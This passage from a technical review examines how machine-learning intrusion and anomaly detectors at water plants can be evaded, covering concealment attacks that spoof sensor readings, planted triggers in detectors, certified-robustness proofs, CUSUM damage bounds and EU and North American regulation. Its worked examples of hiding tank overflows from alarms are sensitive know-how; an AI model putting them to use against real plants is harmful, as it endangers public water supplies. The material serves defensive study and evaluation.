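The forest's accuracy was about 27 per cent and its F1 score was 0.12. A model that labelled every flow benign would do almost the same, with an accuracy of 26.9 per cent and an average F1 score of 0.11. The forest may therefore have missed nearly all the attacks, although Raj and colleagues write that it also failed on benign traffic.

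They attribute the collapse to the sharp thresholds in decision trees. The choice of features may also explain it, because the detectors received each flow's identifier and timestamp. If attacks happened in separate time windows, as in CIC-IDS-2018, a forest could reach nearly perfect accuracy by learning when each attack took place. The study measures the size of each change in standard deviations, so if the timestamps had a standard deviation of one day, ε = 0.01 would move a flow by about 14 minutes, which could put it in the wrong window. Repeating the test without identifiers and timestamps would show whether the weakness belongs to random forests or to this dataset. Until then, the result is a weak reason to avoid tree-based detectors, especially since engineers can train trees for robustness and verify them exactly.

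The CNN did clearly better than the LSTM at ε = 0.01 but slightly worse under PGD at both larger budgets. Despite its name, the CNN has six fully connected layers and no convolutional ones, so the results don't show that convolution makes a detector more robust. Raj and colleagues didn't test defences such as adversarial training or smoothing on any of the three models.

### CLEVER scores

Raj and colleagues also report CLEVER scores under the heading of certified robustness. CLEVER (Cross-Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) estimates the smallest change to an input that would alter a model's verdict, using extreme value statistics instead of running a particular attack. Even a correctly computed score is only an estimate, and a smaller change may be enough to alter the verdict.

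The scores in this comparison are average L2 distances between pairs of flows, calculated from 100 flows in each traffic class. The calculation doesn't involve the detector, so the scores would be the same whether the model was robust or fragile. The paper reports scores below 1.5 for reconnaissance attacks such as ping sweeps and above 8.0 for password guessing. Password-guessing flows therefore vary more among themselves, but the scores don't measure how far an intruder would have to change one to evade detection. A separate "perturbability" score uses nearly the same formula, so it adds no independent evidence.

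The study's "diffusion-based reconstruction" test adds Gaussian noise to the average flow of each class and checks whether the detector still recognises the class. It uses no diffusion model and also does not test purification. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that their CLEVER scores are not guarantees and suggest using smoothing or interval bounds to obtain certificates.

Exact verification may be practical for the model they recommend, a CNN with about 340,000 weights and ReLU neurons. Flood and colleagues used Marabou to check one specification on a somewhat larger network in four minutes. Checking a single flow at ε = 0.01 covers a much smaller region than a global specification, so it might be faster. It would also give a proof or a counterexample for that flow instead of another attack score.

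## Detectors that watch the physical process

An intruder who sends well-formed commands to a pump controller may leave nothing unusual in the network traffic, but the water level still changes. Process detectors look for such changes by reading tank levels, flows, pressures and other sensor values, along with the states of valves and pumps. They raise an alarm when the readings differ from what the detector predicted.

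### Predicting the next reading

For simple equipment, the prediction can come from physics. If a tank has base area A, its level h changes from one second to the next by

h(next) = h + (inflow − outflow)/A.

The detector uses a model of the physical process to predict a sensor's next reading, then compares the prediction with the actual reading. The difference is called the residual, and a large residual means that the sensor, a valve or the model is wrong. For processes without a convenient equation, engineers fit a model to recorded data or train a neural network on normal operation.

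*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) studies an autoencoder that reads the latest values of every sensor and averages its squared reconstruction errors over all of them. The alarm sounds once this average has stayed for a short period above a threshold, set at the average's 99.5th percentile on normal data.

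An intruder faces different obstacles here than with a traffic detector. Physics ties the readings together, so a false tank level has to agree with the flows and pump states around it. The readings also form a time series, so he has to produce each false value before the next one is due. He may control only some of the sensors, since a plant usually has several controllers and a distribution network may spread them over many kilometres, but he can set those sensors to any value. A perturbation budget that allows a small change in every feature is therefore a poor model of this attack.

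Researchers can test these detectors on data from real equipment. The best-known source is SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant in Singapore. *SRLR* (2025) describes the SWaT dataset as seven days of normal operation followed by four days with attacks, recorded from 51 sensors and actuators. About 12 per cent of the test readings were recorded during attacks.

### Hiding an attack from the detector

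Erba's team used two other water datasets. BATADAL comes from a simulated distribution network with 43 variables, read every 15 minutes, and includes a year of normal operation. WADI comes from a physical testbed. The team used readings taken every second from 82 of its sensors, covering 14 days of normal operation and 15 attacks over two days. In both datasets, the physical attack was already under way when the simulated intruder altered sensor readings to conceal it.

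They compared three methods of concealment. Replay resends readings from a normal period. The search method requires full knowledge of the detector and adjusts the worst-fitting readings until the alarm stops. The learned method uses the intruder's own autoencoder, trained on intercepted normal readings, and needs no access to the detector. The table shows the share of attack time steps that the detector flagged.

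| Sensors the intruder can alter | Method | BATADAL | WADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No concealment | 60% | 68% |
| All | Replay | 0% | 7% |
| All | Search | 14% | 7% |
| All | Learned | 14% | 31% |
| Those on one controller | Replay | 36% | 64% |
| Those on one controller | Search | 34% | 12% |
| Those on one controller | Learned | 34% | 36% |

Altering as few as 4 of WADI's 82 sensors cut detection to 12 per cent. Averaging the errors over all sensors may contribute to this weakness, because a large error in one sensor has little effect on the average. If only one sensor is wrong, its error must be about nine times as large to produce the same average as equal errors in all 82.

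Replay can backfire when the intruder controls too few sensors, because yesterday's tank level doesn't match today's pump flows. On BATADAL, with sensors chosen to suit the intruder, partial replay made the attack easier to detect until it covered 40 of the 43 variables. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails when the intruder controls less than 95 per cent of the sensors, but their other results don't support such a general rule. On WADI, replay reduced detection from three sensors upwards, and on BATADAL it did so when the intruder replayed everything on one controller.

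The researchers also ran the detector live on the WADI testbed. It caught four of five physical manipulations when the intruder did not conceal them, and none when the intruder did. However, the intruder could alter all 62 monitored sensors, and the researchers simulated the spoofing. The learned method computed the false readings in about 5 milliseconds, well within the 10 seconds between readings. In seven hours without attacks, the detector raised two false alarms, or about seven a day.

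The learned method also worked against two other neural-network designs. In *No Need to Know Physics*, Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) tested four published detectors with false signals that broke the laws of the process, and three were susceptible. This suggests that those detectors had learned something narrower than the physics. An updated version, *Assessing Model-free Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Against Generic Concealment Attacks*, covers six detectors. A later study by the same two researchers, *White-box Concealment Attacks Against Anomaly Detectors for Cyber-Physical Systems*, reports complete evasion of a wide range of detectors, including some that don't use neural networks. Much of this evidence comes from one research group and from water systems. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) extends the work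 to detectors that model the sensors as a graph, and covers attacks that reach a sensor by altering its neighbours.

Adversarial training is hard to apply to these detectors. Erba's team point out that the autoencoder learns only from normal operation, so there are no attack examples to alter. Engineers with labelled attack data can train a supervised detector instead, and *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) trains one on altered SWaT attacks. Such a detector may work only if new attacks resemble the recorded ones.

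An intruder who is present during training can also plant hidden triggers in such detectors. Walita, Erba and colleagues (2023) lowered the detection rate by 48 percentage points this way in *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) compares eleven detectors trained on contaminated SWaT data.

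### A distance that allows for timing

Certificates for time series need a suitable measure of change. Suppose a tank level reads 5, 5, 6, 7, 7 and an altered version reads 5, 5, 5, 6, 7. The second series is the first with the rise one step later, yet the L2 distance between them is √2. Dynamic time warping (DTW) pairs readings from the two series before comparing them. A reading in one series can pair with several consecutive readings in the other, as long as the pairs keep the original order and the two first readings are paired together, as are the two last. The DTW distance is the smallest L2 distance over all such pairings. Here every reading can be paired with an equal one, so the DTW distance is zero.

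Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Fortifying Time Series*, present what they describe as the first certificate for this distance. It covers both evasion and false alarms. They start from randomized smoothing, the noise-and-vote method described earlier, and carry its L2 radius r over to DTW:

1. Add noise to a window of readings many times, compute the anomaly score of each copy and take the median. The median is above the alarm threshold exactly when most copies are, so r is the usual smoothing radius.
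2. Around the original series, draw an envelope that contains, at each time step, every value the series takes within w steps. A version shifted by up to w steps stays inside it.
3. At each step, measure the largest distance Δᵢ from the reading to the edge of the envelope. The furthest that any series inside the envelope can be from the original is R = √(ΣΔᵢ²).
4. If r is no larger than R, the DTW radius is zero. If r is larger, the whole envelope lies inside the certified L2 ball, and the remainder allows some change beyond the envelope.

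The last step relies on the Keogh lower bound, which measures how far a series strays outside the envelope and never exceeds the DTW distance. For r above R, the stated DTW radius is

e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M,

where M is the largest Δᵢ.

This formula overstates the DTW distance that can be certified. The proof assumes that the smallest deviation outside the envelope occurs at a single time step, but a smaller deviation is enough if an intruder spreads it over all the steps. For example, a level might be flat for 5 steps, rise by 0.01 per step for 40 steps and stay flat for another 5. With w = 4 and r = 0.35, R is 0.26 and the formula gives e = 0.196. Moving the rise four steps earlier and adding 0.0155 to every reading gives a series at a DTW distance of at most 0.114 from the original. Its L2 distance is 0.352, just outside the ball that smoothing covers, so a detector could change its verdict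 even though the DTW distance is below e.

The same argument does prove a smaller radius, r − R, which is 0.09 in this example. Both formulas give a positive radius for the same inputs, so the correction doesn't affect the published share of windows with a certificate. But the published radii are too large, by an amount that varies with the data.

Even with the correction, the certificate adds no protection beyond ordinary smoothing. Every series within the DTW radius is also within the L2 radius, because the proof fits the DTW region inside the L2 region. The certificate does add information about timing, since an L2 radius alone doesn't show whether a harmless-looking delay is covered.

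### Certified results on time series

Liu and colleagues tested three neural-network detectors, COUTA, TimesNet and DeepSVDDTS, on eight datasets. They used windows of 50 time steps, 1,000 noisy copies, σ = 0.5 and w = 4. The table gives the range across the three detectors for five of the datasets.

| Data | Windows with a certificate | Mean DTW radius as published |
|---|---|---|
| Water (NIPS-TS-WATER) | 95 to 99% | 0.070 to 0.189 |
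| Computer servers (SMD) | 57 to 94% | 0.032 to 0.255 |
| Mars rover (MSL) | 56 to 74% | 0.056 to 0.123 |
| Soil moisture and telemetry (SMAP) | 51 to 54% | 0.037 to 0.052 |
| Credit cards | 52 to 99.9% | 0.028 to 0.232 |

None of the data come from SWaT, WADI or BATADAL. The water set is the closest to an industrial process. It has nine channels, and 1.05 per cent of its readings are anomalous, but Liu's team don't state where it was recorded or whether any of the anomalies were attacks. The result is therefore not yet evidence about intrusions at a plant.

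The high certified share on the water data also includes wrong verdicts. The best case left 0.54 per cent of windows uncertified, and these could include about half of all the anomalous windows. A high certified share can be misleading: on the credit-card data, COUTA certified 99.9 per cent of windows with an F1 score of 0.003. Even the better F1 scores may overstate the detectors' performance, because the study uses point adjustment, which counts a whole anomalous period as detected if the detector flags any moment of it. Bhattacharya, Mukherjee and colleagues describe such adjustments as heuristic in *Towards Unbiased Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detector*.

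Some of the largest published radii can't be right for the stated settings. With 1,000 copies at σ = 0.5, the sampling ceiling limits the L2 radius to 1.23, and a DTW radius can't exceed that limit either. But the published maximum for DeepSVDDTS is above 2.2 on three datasets. Either those runs used different settings or the calculation contains an error.

An attack test gave more encouraging results. On the water data, an attacker with a DTW budget of 1.0 reduced COUTA's F1 score from 0.52 to 0.24. Under the same attack, the score was 0.42 with ordinary smoothing and 0.53 with the new method. The conversion to DTW can't explain this difference, because it changes only the reported radius, not the verdict. The more likely cause is the denoising step Liu's team added or the way they combined the scores. The attack budget was far larger than the average certified radius, so the proof doesn't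 support the result.

The main problem for a plant is that an attacker can change sensor readings by much more than the certificates cover. A radius of 0.189 covers a constant error of 0.027 in one sensor throughout a 50-step window. The intruder in Erba's study could replace a reading with any value from its normal range. Lowering a normalised tank level from 0.9 to 0.3 for the whole window would produce an L2 distance of 4.2, far outside any certificate these settings allow.

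A proof that covers an intruder who controls a few sensors would have to limit how many he controls instead. Engineers could adapt the random packet deletion described earlier, hiding each sensor in each copy with a probability of 90 per cent. If the intruder controls four sensors, all four are hidden in 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent, of the copies, so he can change at most 34 per cent of the votes. If more than 84 per cent of the copies had voted for an alarm, he could not cancel it, whatever values he chose. But with 82 sensors, each copy would show only about eight, which may be too few to check one reading against another.

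### Bounding the damage instead of the verdict

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, assume an intruder who knows the model, the test and the alarm threshold, and always adapts the attack to stay just below that threshold. The detection rate is then zero by definition, so they measure how far the intruder can push the process per unit of time. They plot this against the average time between false alarms, because a more sensitive detector restricts the intruder more but also interrupts staff with false alarms more often.

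The result depends strongly on how the detector uses its residuals. A stateless test compares each residual with a threshold and then forgets it. A stateful test keeps a running total. The common CUSUM version starts with S = 0 and updates it at each step to

S(next) = max(0, S + |residual| − δ).

The allowance δ stops normal noise from accumulating, and the alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold τ.

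Suppose a tank at the pumping station fills at 15 mm a minute. The controller opens the inlet when the level falls to 0.5 m and closes it at 0.8 m, and the tank overflows at 1.1 m. Urbina's testbed has the same three levels. The intruder controls only the level sensor and reports a level below the real one. The detector checks the level once a minute, using either a stateless test that tolerates 10 mm or CUSUM with δ = 2 mm and τ = 20 mm.

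To evade the stateless test, the attacker reports a rise of 5 mm a minute, which makes every residual exactly 10 mm. The detector bases each prediction on the last reported level, so it does not track the accumulated error. After 40 minutes the tank overflows while the sensor reads 0.7 m. With CUSUM, the attacker can use up the 20 mm once and then add only 2 mm of error a minute.

| Time | Largest hidden error, stateless | Largest hidden error, CUSUM |
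|---|---|---|
| 10 min | 100 mm | 40 mm |
| 30 min | 300 mm | 80 mm |
| 60 min | 600 mm | 140 mm |
| 140 min | 1,400 mm | 300 mm |

With CUSUM, the reported level reaches 0.8 m after about 25 minutes, and the controller closes the inlet with the real level at about 0.87 m. The tank doesn't overflow on that filling, but the intruder can carry the error over to later fillings, and after 140 minutes the error reaches the 300 mm he needs. The operator would have to check the level independently more often than every 140 minutes, for example with a float switch that the intruder can't reach.

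The CUSUM column follows from a short proof. If S never exceeds τ, the residuals over n steps can add up to at most τ + nδ. The real and reported levels can therefore differ by no more than this sum, plus any error in the tank model. The bound holds for every intruder strategy, including untried ones, but only if the flow and valve readings in the model are genuine.

### Measured limits on water and power systems

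Urbina and colleagues compared a stateless test with CUSUM on SWaT, using 20 undetected attacks on a tank, averaging 40 minutes each. With the stateless test, the attacks could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was so low that it caused many false alarms. CUSUM prevented spills at a setting with one false alarm every 170 minutes. That is still more than eight a day from one tank, and the estimate comes from only eight hours of normal operation.

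Acidity was harder to control. A pH below 5 damages the plant's filtration membranes, and no model could indefinitely stop an undetected attacker from lowering the pH past that level. The best, a complex nonlinear model, delayed the attacker by more than five minutes, compared with less than three for the alternatives. A bound this short is useful only if something can shut off the acid automatically.

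Stateful tests also did better on their data from a large US water utility with more than 100 controllers. Models that used correlations between signals restricted the attacker more than models of single signals, as long as the attacker controlled only one signal. In simulations of a power grid, the ordinary control system provided some protection because its integral controller, which responds to accumulated error, eventually cancelled a hidden attack on an actuator and returned the frequency to 60 Hz. The frequency could still deviate widely before then, and a sudden deviation above 0.5 Hz can damage generators.

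*Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) found in simulations that CUSUM was sensitive to tuning and did worse against gradual attacks than PASAD, a detector that learns the normal structure of a signal. This doesn't contradict the bound, which concerns how much damage an undetected attack can do, because the study compares how well the two detectors catch particular attacks. The result suggests that an operator should expect poor results from CUSUM when the process model is inaccurate.

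The bound no longer holds if the intruder controls all the sensors and actuators, because he can then report exactly what the model predicts while driving the plant however he likes. Urbina's team also lists some physical systems, such as chaotic ones, where the dynamics can hide an attack.

### What a plant operator gets from each guarantee

| Guarantee | What the operator learns | Intruder it covers | Main condition |
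|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic certificate | Which changes to a flow can't remove its alarm | One who reshapes traffic within set limits | The detector flags the original attack |
| Time-warping certificate | Which small errors and delays in a window of readings can't change the verdict | One who alters any sensors, but only slightly | The process changes slowly enough for smoothing to cover the envelope |
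| Impact bound | How far a level or temperature can drift without an alarm | One who uses any strategy on the sensors he controls | The process model is accurate and its other inputs are genuine |

The impact bound is the easiest to use in a safety decision because its result is in millimetres and minutes, and the operator can compare it with the height of the tank. Unlike a certificate, it also covers attacks that the detector misses. Certificates are more useful where nobody can model the physics, or where the intruder wants to steal data or prepare a later attack and hasn't yet touched the process.

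An impact bound applies only until the alarm. If staff take 15 minutes to respond and the inlet stays open, the level in the example rises by another 225 mm. That leaves only 75 mm of the 300 mm margin for undetected drift, and an intruder could use that up in about 28 minutes with the CUSUM settings above.

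## What laws and infrastructure regulators require

Neither European Union law nor the rules for the North American power grid require anyone to prove that an intrusion detector resists evasion. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because it names adversarial examples as a threat, but it probably doesn't apply to most intrusion detectors. The grid rules require operators to look for intruders on their internal networks but set no minimum detection rate. The most specific advice on testing AI in industrial plants is in voluntary guidance.

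### Article 15 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts most of its technical duties on companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and keep it throughout its life. It must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, such as a failed sensor. It must also resist outsiders who try to change its outputs by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The listed attacks include data poisoning, which corrupts the training data, and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. Traffic altered to evade an intrusion detector fits this definition of an adversarial example.

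The supplier must take measures against such inputs "where appropriate". These measures may prevent, detect or respond to attacks, so a supplier could train the detector on altered traffic, restrict access to it or watch for suspicious inputs. A certificate could serve as evidence, but Article 15 doesn't mention proofs. It also doesn't specify a perturbation budget, any attack that a system must withstand or a maximum evasion rate.

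Article 15 requires suppliers to state accuracy in the instructions for use, along with the metrics they used. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give the levels of robustness and cybersecurity against which the supplier tested the system. Neither article specifies the metrics, so a supplier could report overall accuracy, which can be high even for a detector that misses every attack.

Other parts of the Act impose the duty to test. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds the supplier has set in advance, and Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include the test reports and the metrics for robustness. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from a German research institute, also calls for recorded robustness tests. A certified detection rate would suit these provisions well. But a supplier could also report the result of a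 single weak attack, which may be poor evidence of robustness, as the later attacks on DiffPure showed.

Suppliers of the infrastructure systems on the Act's own high-risk list carry out the conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the legal requirements) themselves, so no outside assessor has to agree with their choice of test.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in Article 15 of the Act and aims to help the people writing standards and measurement methods. Part of the difficulty is that machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both attackers and natural changes in the data, while the Act deals with faults and errors under robustness and adversarial examples under cybersecurity. This division affects intrusion detectors because a supplier can meet the cybersecurity part of Article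 15 by complying with a different law, the Cyber Resilience Act.

### Which detectors count as high-risk

Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems. One group the Act lists as high-risk is safety components used in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. This group excludes railways and aviation because separate product laws cover AI in their equipment.

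*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them.

Under Recital 55 of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify as safety components. Courts use recitals, which are part of a law's preamble, to interpret its articles, but a recital can't override an article.

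In 2026 the European Commission applied the recital in draft guidelines. Its *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of an AI system that monitors a power grid's communication networks, looks for unusual traffic and alerts security staff. This system isn't high-risk, because its only purpose is cybersecurity and it works independently of the OT systems that control the grid. The description also fits the detector at the pumping station, which analyzes a copy of the traffic and sends alarms to staff.

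The draft guidelines also limit this high-risk category to systems used by organisations designated as "critical entities" under a separate EU directive, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The same product could therefore be high-risk at a large water company but not at a small one. Operators don't have to tell suppliers about their designation. They can instead require compliance with the high-risk rules in their procurement documents.

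### A detector that can stop the pumps

Suppose a water company connects the detector's alarm to a relay that stops the pumps. The detector then no longer serves cybersecurity alone, so recital 55 probably doesn't exempt it. It also appears to meet the new definition of a safety component in both ways. The company uses it to prevent physical damage, and its failure could cause harm, because a false alarm could cut off the water supply.

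The amended Act strengthens this reading. A new paragraph excludes AI that serves only non-safety purposes such as convenience, efficiency or quality control, but it doesn't list cybersecurity. The next paragraph includes AI systems whose failure would endanger health and safety. The exemption for security products therefore rests on a recital and draft guidelines, while the rule about dangerous failures is in an article.

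The Commission's grid example suggests that that rule does not cover a detector that only raises alarms, although a literal reading might include one, since a missed intruder can do physical harm. The table compares four arrangements with the Commission's examples. Its last column is an interpretation, not a ruling.

| What the detector does | Closest example or function in the draft guidelines | Likely result |
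|---|---|---|
| Reads copied traffic and alerts security staff | Cybersecurity monitoring of grid networks, out of scope | Not high-risk |
| Blocks suspicious network connections | No close example | Unclear, and depends on whether a wrongly blocked command could endanger anyone |
| Watches tank levels and helps staff decide on a shutdown | Grid anomaly detection that supports shutdown decisions, in scope | Probably high-risk, but a similar example is out of scope |
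| Stops the pumps itself | Controlling or limiting possible harm, one of six safety functions | High-risk if the operator is a designated critical entity |

The third row is uncertain because the Commission's examples are hard to tell apart. An AI system that detects anomalies in grid data is in scope if it supports decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdown, but out of scope if it detects them for a human operator to check. A system that warns the control centre of a coming outage is also out of scope, because it is only one of several precautions. A process detector like those Urbina and colleagues studied could be in or out of scope, which may depend on whether the plant has other protection, such as a float switch, that works without the detector.

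The supplier determines a product's intended purpose, and an operator that changes it can take on the supplier's legal duties. If the supplier sells the detector only for cybersecurity and the water company connects it to the pumps, the company has changed the detector's intended purpose. Article 25 then gives the company the supplier's duties, including those in Article 15.

The 2026 amendment requires the original supplier to help in such cases by providing technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the supplier has clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system, which gives suppliers a reason to specify this. If they do, the water company would have to demonstrate the robustness of a model it may be unable to inspect. It might still be able to use randomized smoothing, but it would need a way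 to feed the detector altered flow records.

### Dates, standards and older systems

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other safety laws. Its stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up the national authorities that will enforce the Act.

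The most important of these documents are harmonised standards. A supplier that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. In July 2026 the amending regulation still described the standards as delayed and directed the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time. Until a harmonised standard on robustness exists, suppliers must decide for themselves what "appropriate" means and defend that decision if an authority questions it.

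Some detectors will not have to meet the duties for years. According to McCann FitzGerald, systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly. If a public authority uses the system, the supplier has until 2 August 2030 to comply. The exemption covers a type and model rather than an individual unit, so a supplier that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A plant could therefore install a new unit in 2029 that has never been tested for robustness under the Act.

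Retraining a learned detector on new traffic leaves the program's structure as it was but can change its verdicts. The amending regulation doesn't specify whether this counts as a significant change in design. Suppliers could retrain for years under the exemption if it doesn't, but counting it would discourage them from updating detectors as normal traffic drifts.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers almost all hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. Unlike the AI Act, it clearly applies to intrusion detectors, whether or not they use machine learning. Annex III lists intrusion detection and prevention systems in class II, the stricter of its two classes of important products. Classification depends on a product's core function, so a larger control system isn't in class II merely because it contains a detector.

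Manufacturers of class II products must have an outside body examine the product type or approve their quality system, unless the product has a suitable European cybersecurity certificate. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's date for infrastructure systems.

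These requirements concern the security of the product itself. The manufacturer must assess the product's risks, use secure default settings, limit the ways attackers can reach it, fix vulnerabilities and test its security regularly. None of these steps measures how many attacks the detector catches, so an assessor could approve a well-protected device that an intruder can evade by adding a few packets.

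The Act's definitions leave some room for a stricter interpretation. Products must reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and it counts as exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively under practical operating conditions. A published method of reshaping real packets that reliably evades a particular detector could therefore count as a known exploitable vulnerability. An attack that only edits feature vectors probably wouldn't, because nobody has shown that an intruder could carry it out.

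Applied strictly, that interpretation might keep most learned detectors off the market, because researchers have evaded nearly every kind they have tested. A workable rule would need to limit how easily a detector can be evaded, for example by setting a maximum success rate for a stated attack or a minimum certified detection rate. The European standards body ETSI is drafting a standard for this product category, which would be a natural place to set such a limit.

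The threshold would also matter under the AI Act. Under its new Article 42(3), a high-risk system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act also meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, including the duty to address adversarial examples. The manufacturer's declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection Article 15 requires. If assessors accept declarations that cover only ordinary software security, a detector could satisfy both laws without anyone having tried to evade it.

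### Duties on European operators

Both acts deal mainly with suppliers. The EU's NIS2 directive separately requires operators of essential services to manage risk, handle incidents and have procedures for checking whether their security measures work. It does not specify a robustness test for machine-learning detectors.

Germany goes further and has required operators of critical infrastructure to use attack-detection systems since May 2023. The systems must continuously and automatically collect and evaluate suitable data from the running plant. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) grades operators' implementation on a maturity scale from 0 to 5. The scale measures an operator's processes, such as how it plans logging and responds to events, so a high grade doesn't show how the detector would perform against altered traffic.

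### Internal monitoring on the North American grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes security standards for the high-voltage grid, and the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) makes them mandatory. NERC's standard on monitoring inside a network, *CIP-015-1*, applies to control systems that NERC classes as high-impact and to medium-impact ones that outside networks can reach. It doesn't cover water or transport, so it wouldn't apply to the pumping station even if the station were in the United States.

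Grid operators must have documented processes for three tasks:

1. Collect data on network activity, with a risk-based reason for the choice of data feeds.
2. Use at least one method to detect anomalous activity in those data.
3. Use at least one method to evaluate what it finds and decide what to do.

The detection method can be a learned detector or a simple comparison with normal traffic. The standard mentions neither machine learning nor robustness, and it sets no detection rate, false-alarm limit or test. Auditors look at documents such as the monitoring system's settings, the baseline of normal traffic and records of detected events. Having no detection method is a high-severity violation, but the severity scale does not cover a method that works badly.

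FERC's Order No. 887 of January 2023 called for operators to identify anomalous activity "to a high level of confidence", partly by keeping traffic logs and making it harder for attackers to remove evidence. FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025), or Order No. 907, then approved a standard that does not quantify that confidence. *FERC Moves To Bolster Cybersecurity* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, presents the new standard as an improvement on rules that did not require monitoring inside the network. Operators now have a second chance to detect an intruder who has passed the firewall, though nobody has measured how likely they are to succeed.

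The data-retention rule requires operators to keep data only on activity they have judged anomalous, at least until they have finished dealing with it. If an intruder reshapes his traffic so that the detector labels it benign, the operator may delete the only record of the attack. Investigators would then have no evidence of the evasion, and engineers would have no example for testing or retraining the detector. An operator with a learned detector should therefore keep a sample of benign-labelled traffic for longer than the standard requires.

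The standard does require operators to protect monitoring data against unauthorised deletion or modification. This makes stored training data harder to poison, but an intruder can still generate misleading traffic for the sensors to record.

### The wider version of the standard

When FERC approved the standard in June 2025, it told NERC to close a remaining gap by extending monitoring to systems outside the protected perimeter that control electronic and physical access, according to NERC's *Project 2025-02 Internal Network Security Monitoring Standard Revision*. The revision, described in NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard CIP-015-2* (2025), changes which networks operators must monitor. Its examples of evidence for evaluating anomalies are still documents about methods, responses and escalation.

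FERC approved CIP-015-2 on 10 August 2026. According to Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2*, the current standard becomes enforceable at control centres on 1 October 2028. The new one replaces it a year later and takes full effect on 1 October 2031. Dragos lists engineering workstations, from which the intruder in the pumping-station example operates, among the assets for a stage in 2030.

Dragos also reports that only 46 per cent of the industrial environments it assessed had adequate network monitoring. The company sells monitoring products, and its clients may not be typical, so this is a rough indication at best. It may explain why regulators have concentrated on getting detectors installed, since robustness matters little at a site where nobody monitors the internal network.

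The new version may also apply in Canada. The Ontario energy board's review period ends on 31 October 2026, according to *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2026) from IESO, the province's electricity system operator. Two of the 251 votes cast on the standard came from companies whose rates the board regulates, and one of them voted against it while the other abstained.

### The joint guidance on AI in operational technology

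*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the most detailed official text on AI in industrial plants. The US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote it with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Following it is voluntary.

The guidance advises operators to test an AI system on separate equipment first, then on more realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then in the live plant. They should regularly update their threat models and include adversarial inputs and data poisoning in them. The guidance also recommends red teaming, in which specialists attack the system to find its weaknesses. It neither requires nor recommends certified robustness, and it doesn't specify how strong the attacks should be.

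Its advice on false alarms is more relevant to intrusion detection. The agencies say operators should know what rates of false positives and false negatives to expect, and how the false positives compare with the base rate of true positives. They also warn that alarm errors distract operators and may lead to further mistakes or unnecessary downtime.

The guidance is more cautious about AI that directly controls a plant. It recommends limiting this control unless a person is involved, because problems can grow before staff notice them, and setting thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation. It also states that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". A water company following this advice would be reluctant to let a language-model detector stop its pumps, regardless of the detector's certified accuracy.

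The guidance treats intrusion detection mostly as a tool for protecting AI systems, alongside encryption and access controls. It includes little about attacks on intrusion detectors that are themselves AI systems. An operator could apply the general advice on adversarial inputs to such a detector, but would have to work out independently what position the attacker holds and which traffic changes are feasible.

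The agencies acknowledge that existing AI standards mostly suit office IT and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards used in industry. The law firm Pillsbury comments that the principles leave practical questions open, such as how to evaluate vendors and allocate liability. The certification experiments suggest some questions to ask vendors, such as which changes a certificate covers and at what false-alarm rate.

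Other US advice is meant to limit the harm an undetected intruder can do. ExecutiveGov, a government news site, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) has published guidance on "zero trust" for OT in defence and national-security settings. Under zero trust, operators assume that an intruder may already be inside and continuously verify users, devices and communications. At the pumping station, a controller might require fresh authorisation for a command to stop the pumps, even one from the engineering workstation. This could block an attack that the detector misses, unless the intruder has also stolen the operator's credentials.

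### NIST on certified defences

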